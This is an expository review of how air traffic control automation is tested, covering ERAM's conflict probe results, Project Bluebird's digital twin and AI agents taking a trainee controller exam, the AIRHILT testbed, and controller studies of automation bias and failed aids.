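Extending the look-ahead from 5 to 20 minutes caught only 92 more conflicts but more than tripled the number of alerts, which were counted again at each one-minute check. The longer look-ahead gave earlier warnings, but over 80% of alerts for conflicts more than six minutes away were false.

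A published false alert rate also depends on what the testers divide by. In a test on two hours of shifted Indianapolis traffic, a prototype FAA probe gave 174 valid alerts and 449 false ones, and 1,715 pairs of aircraft came fairly close without a conflict. Paglione and colleagues divide false alerts by the number of such pairs, which gives 26%. Guerreiro and colleagues divide by the total number of alerts, which would give 72% and is closer to what a controller experiences.

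Rein and colleagues faced the same problem when they assessed whether the FAA's probe was good enough for the main radar screen. They pooled 12 studies of people working with imperfect aids and estimated that an aid starts to help once it is right about 65% of the time, with an uncertainty range of 39% to 72%. The probe scored above this range when they counted every harmless aircraft pair it didn't flag as a correct answer, and below it when they counted none of them. They concluded that controllers would have to help decide which harmless pairs belong in the test.

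*Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Willems, Masalonis and colleagues, 2016) later tested the probe with eight controllers. It improved performance when it appeared on the main screen, but controllers ignored it when it didn't. They also found the many yellow alerts from the older version a nuisance. The benefit is encouraging because it appeared even though a technical problem had made the alerts less reliable than intended, but eight people are a small sample.

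### Six failures out of eight

The largest published test of this kind concerned ERAM (En Route Automation Modernization), the conventional computer system that replaced the older Host system at 20 en route centers, according to the FAA's *En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM)*. ERAM's probe had to perform at least as well as the tools it was replacing. In the formal acceptance test of September 2007, it met two of its eight requirements on prediction and conflict warning. Vivona and colleagues give the results for the six it failed:

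| Requirement | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Level flight segments with altitude badly wrong | 0.16% | 0.88% |
| Climbing or descending segments with altitude badly wrong | 14.3% | 17.9% |
| Missed alerts between aircraft | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| False alerts between aircraft (first of four categories) | 16% | 23% |
| Missed alerts for restricted airspace | 2.0% | 6.2% |
| False alerts for restricted airspace (second of five categories) | 0.7% | 1.0% |

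ERAM missed conflicts between aircraft 2.7 times as often as the limit allowed. For restricted airspace, it was below the false alert limit in three categories and above it in two. The two requirements it met concerned warning time. One of these is listed as a pass at 740 seconds against a requirement of 854, so either a number is wrong or the requirement means something other than its label suggests.

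The testers used time-shifted recordings for the conflict warnings and unaltered recordings for the two altitude requirements, since checking a predicted height doesn't require a conflict. They treated ERAM as a black box, comparing its output with what the aircraft did. This revealed errors in the output but gave little indication of their cause. The contractor and the FAA spent about a year modifying and retesting the software before it met all eight requirements in November 2008.

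One major cause was ERAM's handling of descents. Airspace procedures often require an arriving aircraft to level off at a certain height while descending, and ERAM applied some of these restrictions wrongly. Vivona and colleagues trace a Boeing 737 flying from the Cayman Islands to Newark at 39,000 feet. ERAM included a restriction at 21,000 feet that didn't apply as modelled, so it repeatedly predicted that the aircraft would start descending far too early. The same mistake affected many similar arrivals through Washington's airspace.

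Vivona and colleagues argue that the testers could have found this sooner by sorting the altitude errors into climb, cruise and descent, because a cluster in descending flights would have pointed to the restrictions. They looked again at 36 flights with unacceptable errors in level flight. Before the corrections, 20 of these flights had produced 36 false conflict alerts. Afterwards, 12 of them produced 22. Altitude errors can matter even when they affect under 1% of level segments, because a probe that puts an aircraft at the wrong height can warn of conflicts with traffic that is well clear of it.

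They then separated flights that were following their planned route from those that had left it. For flights on their route, nearly all the horizontal error lay along the track, meaning that ERAM predicted the path correctly but got the ground speed wrong. Sideways error also mattered for flights that had left their route. Engineers can therefore use the on-route flights to work on speed prediction without route errors confusing the results.

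The corrections reduced the along-track error for 150 of the 158 flights in the worst tenth of on-route flights and increased it for eight, in one case by 26 miles. The number of these flights with at least one false alert fell from 84 to 58. These figures probably overstate the improvement, because Vivona and colleagues chose the flights on which the old software did worst, and almost any changed version would do better on those. The results for all traffic are a fairer test. The eight increases in error also show why Paglione and colleagues recommend regression testing, which means rerunning the same scenarios after every software change to look for new errors.

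### Wrong winds, wrong weights and missing plans

Time-shifted traffic also gives testers a fixed set of conflicts for trying bad inputs. They run the probe once with normal data and once with one input altered, so any difference in the results comes from the alteration. Paglione and colleagues put a 60-knot error into the wind forecast for the Indianapolis traffic. False alerts rose from 449 to 522, and missed alerts rose from 37 to 43 out of 211 conflicts.

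To judge whether such differences are more than chance, they look only at cases where the two runs disagree. With the bad wind, the probe raised false alerts for 167 pairs it had previously handled correctly, and stopped raising them for 94. If the wind made no difference, the two numbers should be about equal, and the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(167-94)^2}{167+94} \approx 20.4$$

which is far too large for chance. For missed alerts the disagreements were 12 against 6, which gives a value of 2 and could easily be luck. Paglione and colleagues conclude that the wind error had no significant effect on missed alerts, but 18 disagreements are too few to rule out a harmful one. A sixth more missed conflicts would matter in service.

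The effect still looks small for such a large error. A 60-knot error shifts a predicted position by a mile for every minute ahead, but a probe keeps recomputing from fresh radar positions, so five minutes before a conflict the prediction is off by only about five miles. The predicted positions of two aircraft flying the same way also shift together, so the predicted distance between them barely changes.

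Guerreiro and colleagues smoothed out the noise already in the recordings, then tested their straight-line detector with six kinds of surveillance error. Delaying the position data by 15 seconds nearly doubled the number of conflicts it never detected, from 988 to 1,900. Random errors of about 200 feet a minute in vertical speed raised false alerts by 81%. Over five minutes, such an error puts the predicted height 1,000 feet off, which equals the minimum vertical separation. Yet the number of undetected conflicts fell slightly in that run. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest random variation, but a detector that issues 50% more alerts will also catch more real conflicts by chance.

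These results can't be applied directly to a system like ERAM. Three-quarters of the detector's alerts were false even with perfect data, mostly because it had no information about where the aircraft were meant to go, and that can hide the effect of smaller errors.

Aircraft weight matters most in climbs because a heavier aircraft usually climbs more slowly. Ground systems often have to assume a weight, so a tester can rerun recorded climbs with the assumed weight 10% too high and then 10% too low. If the wrong weight changes the predicted climb rate from 1,800 to 2,000 feet a minute, the predicted height is off by 1,000 feet after five minutes.

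Testing intent means removing information about where the aircraft is going. In the extreme case, *Performance Analysis of a Conflict Probe Utilizing Only State Vector Information*, by Bilimoria and Paglione, evaluates a probe that received no flight plans. A milder test deletes some of the route changes that controllers entered. This imitates a common lapse, in which a controller tells a pilot by radio to fly direct to a later point but doesn't update the computer. The probe then predicts that the aircraft will follow the longer route. Vivona and colleagues explain that it also predicts the wrong height, because an aircraft on a shorter path starts its descent earlier.

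### Predictors that learn from data

A model trained on recorded flights could replace the equations and performance tables inside a probe, and testers could score its warnings in the same way. But time shifting would not show how well the model performs in unfamiliar traffic, because it creates new encounters between aircraft without changing their paths. If the shifted flights come from the same routes and season as the training data, the model has already been trained on very similar tracks.

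Testers would need to keep whole categories of traffic out of the training data, such as every day with thunderstorms, all arrivals at one airport or the months after a route change. They could then compare prediction errors on those flights with errors on ordinary ones at the same look-ahead time. The conflict scenarios should include enough of the unfamiliar flights to show whether larger errors lead to missed alerts.

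Sorting errors by phase of flight and by route would still help locate a fault, since it requires only the predicted and actual tracks. Repairing the fault would be harder. ERAM's engineers could correct the restriction at 21,000 feet, but a learned model may have no single rule to correct. Its developers might have to add training examples, retrain it and rerun every scenario, including those with ordinary traffic.

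## Project Bluebird: examining AI controllers in a digital twin

Software that proposes instructions needs to be tested on traffic that can follow them, which altered recordings don't provide. Project Bluebird has built a simulation of British airspace in which aircraft respond to instructions. It has also built several AI agents, programs that decide when each aircraft should climb, descend or turn. The partners are NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider; the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI; and the University of Exeter. The project started in July 2021 with a £3 million public grant to develop systems that could "work alongside and assist air traffic controllers", according to CANSO's *Propelling the application of artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (2021).

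*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes the agents' intended use as proposing instructions to a human controller. In the project's main tests, however, the agents controlled a sector by themselves. The tests therefore measure how good the agents' advice would be if somebody followed all of it, but not how well a controller would work with it.

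### How the simulation responds

*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital twin of the airspace above 19,500 feet that the London Area Control Centre handles. The twin draws on NATS records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. These include radar positions about every six seconds, flight plans, controllers' instructions, and agreements between neighbouring sectors on where and at what height each aircraft will cross the boundary. The twin also includes the weather forecasts that controllers saw and a later reconstruction of the actual winds.

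Some of the records need correcting. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, give the example of an instruction to descend when ready, which the operational system often stores as an instruction to descend now. A simulated aircraft following that record would descend immediately, so the team uses the radar data to measure how long the pilot waited and corrects the record.

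The user picks one or more sectors to simulate, and aircraft elsewhere replay their recorded flights. When an aircraft enters a chosen sector, the simulation takes over and the aircraft follows instructions from the agent or a human controller until it leaves the airspace. A simple pilot model adds a delay before each manoeuvre. The agent receives the forecast wind but not the actual wind. A single sector runs at about 50 times real speed.

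### Flight paths that vary

Two aircraft of the same type rarely descend in the same way, even after identical instructions. They differ in weight, airline procedures and how quickly the pilot reacts, and the controller usually doesn't know these details. If simulated aircraft always flew one predicted path, an agent could succeed with plans that leave no room for variation. An agent that learns from data might memorise the paths.

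The twin starts from BADA, a standard performance model that the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol maintains. Leaving out a correction for air temperature, BADA calculates the rate of climb or descent as

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \frac{(T - D)\,V}{mg}\,f$$

where $T$ is thrust, $D$ is drag, $V$ is airspeed, $mg$ is the aircraft's weight, and $f$ is the share of the available energy that goes into changing height and not speed. In a descent, drag exceeds thrust, so the rate is negative. BADA uses fixed values for each aircraft type and height, so it always gives the same answer. The twin replaces the fixed drag in a descent with

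$$D(h) = \mu(h) + \sum_i \alpha_i\,\phi_i(h)$$

Here $\mu(h)$ is the average drag at height $h$ for that aircraft type. The curves $\phi_i$ describe the main ways recorded flights differ from the average, and the weights $\alpha_i$ set how strongly each curve applies. For every simulated flight, the twin draws new weights at random from a distribution fitted to recorded flights, then solves the BADA equation. It varies airspeed the same way, and in climbs it varies thrust instead of drag.

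In an invented example, an aircraft descends at 400 knots with almost no thrust and drag equal to a twentieth of its weight. If all the energy goes into changing height, it descends at about 2,000 feet a minute. With 10% more drag, it would descend at about 2,200 feet a minute, and the difference would use up the required vertical separation in five minutes.

This part of the twin learns from data, but the BADA equation prevents it from producing physically impossible flights. It learns about aircraft types rather than individual aircraft, so the twin doesn't yet improve its prediction when live radar shows that a particular flight is descending unusually slowly.

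### How closely it matches real traffic

Pepper and colleagues tested the twin's average prediction, without the random variation, on one week of traffic from July 2019. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the most common type in this airspace, the typical error was 17 knots in airspeed and 566 feet a minute in rate of descent, compared with 23 knots and 1,009 feet a minute for BADA. Although much smaller than BADA's, an error of 566 feet a minute would still use up the vertical separation in under two minutes if it persisted. The test week also falls within the July to September 2019 period that Keane and colleagues give for the training data, so the result is weak evidence of the twin's accuracy in other seasons or later years.

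They also checked whether the random flights vary as much as real ones by comparing their descent times with those of real 737-800 flights kept out of the training data. The share of aircraft that had finished descending by a given time differed between the two groups by at most 16 percentage points. When both groups are ranked from quickest to slowest, flights at the same rank differ by an average of 32 seconds, or about 1,000 feet of height at a descent rate of 2,000 feet a minute.

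It is hard to say whether this is good enough. BADA makes only one prediction, so it can't serve as a benchmark for variation, and Keane and colleagues set no pass mark. For now, they judge the model by whether the curves look similar and whether new versions improve on old ones. Averages can also hide a poor match among the rare, very slow or very steep descents that are most likely to disrupt a plan. Regulators have set legal conditions on simulators for driverless cars, but no detailed standard exists for a digital twin in air traffic control. Keane and colleagues have drawn up a structured list of the evidence such a twin would need, and say they don't yet claim to have assured theirs.

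### Making scenarios harder or rarer

A scenario generator can raise the number of aircraft, change the angles at which they meet, alter the weather or redraw the sector. It can start from real traffic or from simple artificial layouts, and it can reproduce any scenario exactly. Testers can also set the model pilot to misunderstand instructions.

The team has also used large language models to write scenarios. A user asks for, say, two aircraft in trail with a third crossing their path, and the model places them on a simplified map with points 20 miles apart. Keane and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on requests for 2 to 30 aircraft, averaging the results over ten artificial sectors. GPT-5 met every specification after an automatic checker pointed out its mistakes. But a scenario can match the request and still look nothing like real traffic. Keane and colleagues treat realism as a separate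 question, to be answered with real data and controllers' judgement.

The simulation of emergencies is less developed. Users have to set up radio failures, intruding aircraft and losses of cabin pressure by hand, and sudden storms are left for future work. The team also filters emergency, military and police aircraft out of the data. That makes sense for modelling ordinary airliners, but it means the learned flight paths contain no examples of how an aircraft in trouble flies. The twin cannot yet simulate holding patterns, in which aircraft circle while they wait.

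### The trainee controllers' exam

Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, took their test from the Basic course at NATS's training college. New trainees spend five months on the course before advanced training. They work through about 30 practice exercises in an invented sector called Medway, then sit simulator exams. The UK's aviation regulator sets the course's requirements. Over 15 workshops with controllers and instructors, the team worked out which of these requirements a program could reasonably attempt.

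Two agents took the exam. Neither learns from data, though the same exam would work for one that does:

- **Hawk** follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts and studying the training material. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another shortens their routes and gets them to their preferred heights.
- **Falcon** searches for the best plan. It represents each flight as a series of points and heights, then repeatedly adjusts them to find efficient paths that keep the aircraft apart and deliver them to the next sector as agreed.

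Each agent controlled three 30-minute exercises that its developers had not used for practice. An instructor watched each run, wrote a report and graded safety, controlling, planning and coordination with other sectors on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A certified assessor then read all the reports and rated each competency as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass. Assessors have no fixed pass mark and may forgive a small isolated error, but not a pattern of them.

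The team also checked whether instructors could grade agents consistently. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. Their agreement was 0.64, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. They were about as consistent on agents as on humans. Instructors therefore broadly agree about which runs are better, but one instructor's grade is still fairly noisy, which makes the assessor's review important.

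| Agent and date of exam | Competencies passed | Competencies failed |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

In January, Hawk failed to get three aircraft to the heights agreed with the next sector. One missed its height by so much that it affected two other sectors, and Hawk did not instruct it to circle while it changed height. The assessor also found that Hawk's short-term plans did not always account for the wider situation. Its developers changed the rules so that it would detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. In August, every aircraft left the sector at the agreed height.

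This is good evidence that instructors' reports help developers improve an agent. It is weaker evidence of Hawk's general skill, because Carvell and colleagues seem to have used the same three exercises in both rounds. If so, the developers had read detailed reports on Hawk's mistakes in those exercises before the second round.

### Safe by luck or by design

Both agents failed on safety, although neither had a loss of separation, in which aircraft come too close together. The assessor recorded several situations in which Falcon had not *ensured* safety. The comments on Hawk list one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation.

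Trainee controllers learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if they say nothing further. Suppose one aircraft at 30,000 feet needs to climb to 36,000, and another is crossing its path at 34,000. A program might calculate that the two will pass seven miles apart and clear the first aircraft straight to 36,000. This works if the prediction is right. A trainee would clear it to 33,000 feet first, then let it continue once the other aircraft had passed. If the radio failed or the aircraft climbed slowly, the two would still be at least 1,000 feet apart.

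Neither agent lost separation, so a test that only counted losses would have rated both as fully safe. But if losses happened at random, 90 minutes without one would still be compatible with a true rate of up to two an hour. The twin now has an automatic measure of whether separation is ensured, but in this case the instructors exposed the agents' weakness.

A newer agent, Mallard, is meant to apply this principle in its planning. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes how it simulates each plan with different winds, slow pilots and a 15-minute loss of radio contact, and accepts only plans that stay safe throughout. Mallard is also rule-based, and has so far had only early tests in simplified scenarios. It checks its plans in the project's digital twin, so if the team also tests it there, an error in how the twin models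 descents would distort both the plan checks and the test results. A fair test would need a different simulator or recorded flights.

Controllers found other faults when they watched Hawk and Falcon in separate sessions. Procter and colleagues report that Hawk treated one aircraft as a threat to another because it was 12 knots faster, a difference that gains one mile every five minutes. The controllers considered this "basically nothing". They were also baffled that Hawk kept steering another flight that could have gone back to its own route. Falcon displayed complete plans, but these were harder to take in. When an agent repeated a mistake, the controllers became steadily more negative about it. Too much caution is safer than too little, but controllers may stop paying attention to an adviser that keeps flagging harmless traffic.

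### What the exam left out

The twin can represent more kinds of trouble than the agents faced. The team made its simulated aircraft behave like those in the college's own simulator, which respond to the same instructions in the same way each time, so that the exam exercises kept the conflicts the college had designed. The match was close, with average errors in the three exercises of at most about a quarter of a mile horizontally and 40 feet vertically, though in the worst exercise 8% of aircraft strayed beyond the instructors' tolerance of 2.5 miles or 500 feet. However, copying the simulator meant the exam didn't use the varied flight paths that are the twin's main advance.

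| Condition | In the digital twin | In the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Varied climbs, descents and speeds | Yes | No |
| Wind | Yes, including forecast errors | Optional |
| Pilot mishears an instruction | Yes, adjustable | Checking pilots' replies excluded |
| Spoken or congested radio | Text only, with no waiting for a free channel | Excluded |
| Radio failure | Set up by hand | None reported |
| Intruder or loss of cabin pressure | Set up by hand | None reported |
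| Sudden storm | Planned | None reported |
| Aircraft without a working transponder | Shown as if it had one | Excluded |
| Radar outage or false positions | Not described | None reported |

A transponder sends an aircraft's identity and height to the radar, so its failure is a basic form of degraded sensing. The exam also excluded checks on whether an aircraft's reported height is right. Keane and colleagues say the college's exercises can include radio failures, but Carvell and colleagues don't report any in the three exams, and the exercises are confidential. Outsiders can test their own agents in *BluebirdATC*, Project Bluebird's open-source version of the twin, but they can't rerun the exam.

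As a stress test, then, the exam covers difficult but ordinary traffic. It provides almost no evidence about degraded sensing or system faults.

### Would a pass show competence?

Suppose that Hawk's developers fix the remaining problem and it passes. A pass would still mean less for Hawk than for a trainee.

One reason is that the exam is only part of the evidence about a human trainee. Instructors have watched the trainee for months, written and oral exams cover other knowledge, and the simulator exams also assess communication and how the trainee copes with mistakes. The agents are not assessed in any of these ways.

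The larger reason is that people who are good at one part of the job tend to be good at the others. A trainee who can keep a busy sector safe and explain the plan will almost certainly react to an aircraft that suddenly descends without permission, even if no exercise included one. NATS can also check this kind of assumption by tracking how trainees who passed perform later in their careers. Hawk's skill with crossing traffic, by contrast, comes from rules about crossing traffic, and it may not have the rules it would need for an aircraft that stops answering. An emergency might leave Falcon with no plan that meets all its requirements. Kent and colleagues note that agents that learn by trial and error often issue a stream of tiny changes in heading or speed, which no trainee would do.

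The same problem affects other human licensing tests. Carvell and colleagues cite earlier work that tested language models on the US medical licensing exam and the bar exam. A language model can pass a bar exam and still invent court cases, a failure that examiners had little reason to test for in human candidates.

Failing is more informative. An agent that doesn't reliably ensure separation in a beginner's exercise is not ready for harder ones, whatever its other abilities. So the exam works well as a filter, with one complication. Falcon lost marks partly because its solutions didn't resemble the techniques that trainees learn. For a fully automatic system that might be unfair, since an unfamiliar solution can be perfectly safe. For decision support it seems right to me*—*

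the controller has to understand each proposal quickly and be able to take over halfway through it.

Carvell and colleagues argue that the Basic course, though simpler than real operations, captures the core of the job better than most academic versions of it, and that numbers alone leave out much of what makes controlling good. They don't claim that an agent that passes would be ready for live traffic. They plan to add more procedures and to work out how the human factors part of the exam should apply to a machine. Pepper and colleagues say a comprehensive safety evaluation would also consider radio failures and airspace intrusions.

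That is a fair defence of the exam as a research tool. But Pepper and colleagues also cite the exam when they write that current agents are "already nearing" human proficiency in routine scenarios. The results don't support that yet. Hawk narrowly failed an exam from the first stage of training because it did not pass the safety part.

Keane and colleagues set a more demanding standard. They want agents to match experienced controllers in each real sector, across different dates and seasons, and to take all 12 versions of the trainee exam. The tests would also have to include storms. According to Aerospace America, the partners planned to feed live traffic data to an agent during 2026. No results from this shadow running had appeared by early December.

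### AIRHILT: radio speech, cameras and position reports

AIRHILT, an open testbed from the Georgia Institute of Technology, focuses on some of what the Bluebird exam leaves out. Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues (2025) built it to test assistants that warn pilots or controllers of danger. An assistant receives radio speech, images from cameras on aircraft or the control tower, and ADS-B reports, in which aircraft broadcast their own positions. People can take the role of pilot or controller.

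Testers can degrade these inputs by adding radio noise, reducing visibility, and scripting calls that the pilot never hears or that the controller addresses to the wrong aircraft. Vehicles can ignore an order to stop short of the runway, and animals can wander onto it. In the air, an intruder may send no ADS-B reports, so only the cameras can detect it. But Garib and colleagues don't describe a way to delay or falsify position reports. They also exclude mechanical failures from the current version, although one of their emergency scenarios involves a failed engine.

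The example assistant uses learned models to transcribe speech and find aircraft in images, and hand-written rules to determine whether to issue a warning, which a language model may reword. In one test, the controller clears an arriving aircraft to land on runway 01. The pilot reads back "runway 19", which is the same strip from the opposite end. The controller misses the error and then clears another aircraft to take off from runway 01.

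Garib and colleagues ran each type of runway conflict ten times with varying noise and visibility. The first warning came an average of 7.7 seconds after the conflict began. Transcribing a radio call took 5.9 seconds, while analysing an image took 0.4. But the cameras typically did not detect an aircraft until it was about 125 metres away, which an airliner landing at 140 knots covers in under two seconds.

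These early results cover only one of six groups of scenarios. They include average delays but not rates of missed or false alerts, and they don't separate clear conditions from poor ones, so we can't tell how much the noise or low visibility mattered. Garib and colleagues have not yet run controlled studies with pilots or controllers, and they warn that computer-generated images may differ from real camera images. AIRHILT currently offers a wider choice of degraded inputs than the Bluebird exam, but much less evidence about how any assistant performs with them.

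## Controllers when the aid is wrong or goes silent

Project Bluebird's exam tested its agents without a human controller. A controller who works with such a tool has to notice when it is wrong and manage without it when it stops working. Researchers study this by making an aid fail on purpose while people use it in a simulator.

### Worse than having no aid

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, ran two experiments with experienced, fully qualified controllers. The simulated traffic flew under Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots and controllers would share decisions. The controllers had an aid for detecting conflicts. In the experiment where the aid was reliable, they performed better with it and their mental workload fell. In the other, the aid was inaccurate, and they detected one particular conflict better without it.

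This doesn't mean that an imperfect aid is useless. An aid can reduce the total number of conflicts a controller misses and still make the controller worse at finding the ones it doesn't flag. The share of conflicts that the controller notices is

$$P(\text{noticed}) = r\,a + (1-r)\,u$$

where $r$ is the share that the aid flags, $a$ is the chance that the controller acts on a flagged conflict, and $u$ is the chance that the controller notices an unflagged one.

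Suppose, using invented figures, that a controller without an aid notices 90% of conflicts. With an aid that flags 95% of them, the controller acts on 99% of the flagged conflicts but notices only half of the rest. The controller now catches about 97% of all conflicts, but a conflict that the aid misses is five times as likely to go unnoticed as it would be without the aid. If a poor data feed then cuts the share that the aid flags to 70%, the controller catches only 84% and would do better with the aid switched off. In this example, the aid helps only when it flags more than about 82% of conflicts.

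This may explain why the findings on imperfect aids seem inconsistent. The FAA's conflict probe helped controllers in a simulation even when its alerts were less reliable than intended, but that result is about overall performance, while Metzger and Parasuraman's warning is about a single conflict. Averages also give little guidance on how many missed alerts are tolerable. Across the studies they pooled, Rein and colleagues found no statistically reliable link between an aid's benefit and the share of real events it detected.

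### A learned tool that misses most go-arounds

Pilots sometimes abandon a landing and climb away, a manoeuvre called a go-around. If another aircraft has just taken off from the same runway, the two may come too close. In *Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support*, Beller, Özer and colleagues studied how tower controllers might use a machine-learning model that predicts go-arounds at Munich airport.

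The model's data covered 227,044 approaches, of which 646 ended in a go-around. When an aircraft is two miles from the runway, 88% of the model's go-around predictions are correct, but the model predicts only 34% of go-arounds. At those rates, 100,000 approaches would include about 285 go-arounds. The model would predict 97 of them, miss 188 and give 13 false warnings.

Five controllers tried out the go-around predictions in a simple simulator with one arriving and one departing aircraft. The team scripted the predictions, including false ones, to see what tactics the controllers would use. It left out go-arounds that came without a warning, assuming they would be much the same as go-arounds today.

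Metzger and Parasuraman's result is a reason to doubt that assumption. Controllers who get used to a red symbol before a go-around may watch an approach less closely when no symbol appears, and about two-thirds of go-arounds would come without one. Controllers could also learn quickly that a missing symbol means little, but a controller handling 30 arrivals an hour would see a go-around that the tool missed only about once in 18 hours of work. The trial can't settle which effect is stronger. Controllers' willingness to work with the predictions was presumed, so the trial didn't test their trust in them either.

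### How errors get past people

Psychologists use the word complacency for checking the raw data too little. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for people's attention. The word is a little unfair because it suggests laziness. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) describes models of attention in which people look at information according to how useful they expect it to be and how much effort it takes to get. If an aid has been right for months, rechecking its work gains almost nothing on most days, and the controller has other aircraft to look at.

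A conflict detection tool can also draw controllers' attention away from the radar display when the tool is working properly. In 2011 and 2012, aircraft in Swedish airspace lost separation even though an automated conflict detection tool was working as designed. Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, tracked controllers' eye movements in the field to look for an explanation. They suggest that examining the potential conflicts the tool flags may leave controllers less time to search for conflicts themselves. If so, telling controllers to take the tool more seriously could make the problem worse.

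Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice too much weight and follow it even when it is wrong. *Traffic Flow Management Tools* (Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis, 2017) studied this bias in 16 volunteers at the FAA's technical center who had no experience managing traffic flows. They rerouted aircraft around severe weather, balancing storms, congestion and delay, while an aid recommended one or more routes. In some scenarios its recommendations were often poor, but this did little harm when the volunteers had time to compare the routes themselves. When they were busy with other tasks, they relied on the aid more, and the poor advice lowered their scores.

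Half of the volunteers had also learned how the aid arrived at its recommendations and when to trust it. They outperformed the others only under high workload. This suggests that even brief training can help, which gives some support to the complaint that frontline staff heard about SMART only days before its launch. But results from 16 beginners are weak evidence about professional traffic managers.

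Controllers can lose the traffic picture even when they know at once that the aid has failed, so this is a different problem from trusting bad advice. They keep in mind where each aircraft is, where it is going and what they have told it to do, and making the decisions themselves helps to keep this picture current. General Aviation News (2009) describes an experiment in which Sethumadhavan trained 72 people on a simple air traffic simulator with four levels of automation. When the system failed, those who had used more automation were less able to detect collisions.

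More generally, slides from a talk at NASA argue that the more automation does, the more it helps when it is right and the more problems it causes when it fails. The talk proposes making automation transparent, arguing that users who can see what it is doing will stay more aware of the situation. That is plausible, but explanations take time to read, as controllers found with the plans that Project Bluebird's Falcon agent displayed.

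Finally, the workload surges at handover, when the controller takes back the aid's tasks. One of the retired controllers whom Edwards and Lee interviewed said that after losing parts of the flight plan processing, "you have to sort of wing it". Suppose each aircraft needs two seconds of attention a minute with an aid and three without it. With 18 aircraft, losing the aid raises the load from 36 to 54 seconds a minute, which leaves six seconds spare. If the controller also needs ten seconds per aircraft to rebuild a mental picture of the traffic, that adds three minutes of work, which takes half an hour to clear. With 22 aircraft, the routine work alone takes 66 seconds a minute, so the controller never catches up.

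These figures are invented, but they show why a trial has to use the traffic level the aid is meant to make possible, not today's.

### The first failure and the later ones

People who have seen an aid fail start to watch for the next failure. *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (2009) combined 35 flight simulator studies of rare events, such as an unexpected aircraft or vehicle on the runway. How often pilots missed an event depended heavily on whether they had reason to expect it.

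Researchers therefore need to analyse first failures separately from later ones. In a hypothetical study, eight controllers each experience eleven failures. Four of them miss the first failure. After that, all eight know what to look for, and together they miss only 8 of the remaining 80. The pooled miss rate is 14%, but the rate when the failure is a surprise is 50%, which is more relevant to an aid that fails once in several months. That 50% is very uncertain, because with only eight people the true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%. Adding more failures per person doesn't narrow this range, because each controller has only one first failure.

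The estimate that an aid starts to help once it is right about 65% of the time has a similar weakness. Rein and colleagues set out to redo an informal analysis by Wickens and Dixon more rigorously and got a similar figure. Wickens and Dixon had included only studies in which participants had experienced the aid's errors in training, or at least knew that it was imperfect, so their threshold applies to people who already know the aid can be wrong.

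The order of events matters too. In *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (2026), participants handled dense traffic for 24 minutes: eight with advanced tools, including one that resolved conflicts through slight speed changes, then eight with ordinary tools, and finally eight in which the advanced tools malfunctioned. This is an efficient way to observe one person in three conditions, but eight minutes is very little time to become complacent, and the participants had just been working without the advanced tools when the malfunctions began. Controllers who had relied on the tools for a whole shift might cope worse than these participants did.

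### Flight-centric control in a storm

A larger European exercise tested flight-centric control, in which each controller follows a set of aircraft across a whole country instead of managing one sector. Two aircraft in conflict may therefore have different controllers, who depend on software to find the conflict and decide which aircraft should give way. The SESAR Joint Undertaking lists tests of normal operation, abnormal situations and a degraded mode in which individual systems failed. The tools were conventional software.

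Capiot, Martins and Weber, in *Performance Review of Non-Nominal Scenarios in a Validation Exercise*, describe ten runs in simulated Hungarian airspace. Ten controllers from six air traffic organisations took part after a day and a half of training, and none of them knew the airspace. One run took away the tool that detects conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead, another the tool for checking whether a planned manoeuvre was safe, and a third the voice communication system. But Capiot and colleagues give results only for the emergencies, the radio failure and the storm:

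| Run | Minutes | Conflicts less than two minutes away | Of these, without an earlier warning | Average workload (1 to 5) | Average awareness (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two emergency descents | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Two emergency descents | 20 | 4 | 2 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| One aircraft loses radio contact | 40 | 4 | 3 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| Thunderstorm | 60 | 5 | 5 | 1.7 | 3.8 |

The 20-minute tool gave no earlier warning of 11 of the 14 urgent conflicts. The storm is the clearest case. The tool was running as designed but had no information about the storm, so it didn't predict that aircraft would turn away, and its proposed solutions sometimes led them back into the storm.

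The controllers found their own solutions and seldom used the tool's proposals in the four runs, probably because anyone who knew about the storm could see that the proposals were wrong. Some deliberately steered aircraft into a predicted conflict because they knew that the other aircraft would also have to avoid the storm. One said, "I knew it would work and I was right". Other controllers could not see that intention on their screens, so the sudden conflicts made the situation harder to follow. The problem was coordination between people who had all stopped relying on the software, which is nearly the opposite of complacency.

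Controllers handled the emergencies better than one might expect. A label showed every controller which aircraft was in trouble, and those handling other flights moved them out of its way. In a conventional sector, one controller would have had to handle both the emergency and the surrounding traffic. Sharing the work could also ease the surge in workload when a tool fails, provided everyone learns of the failure.

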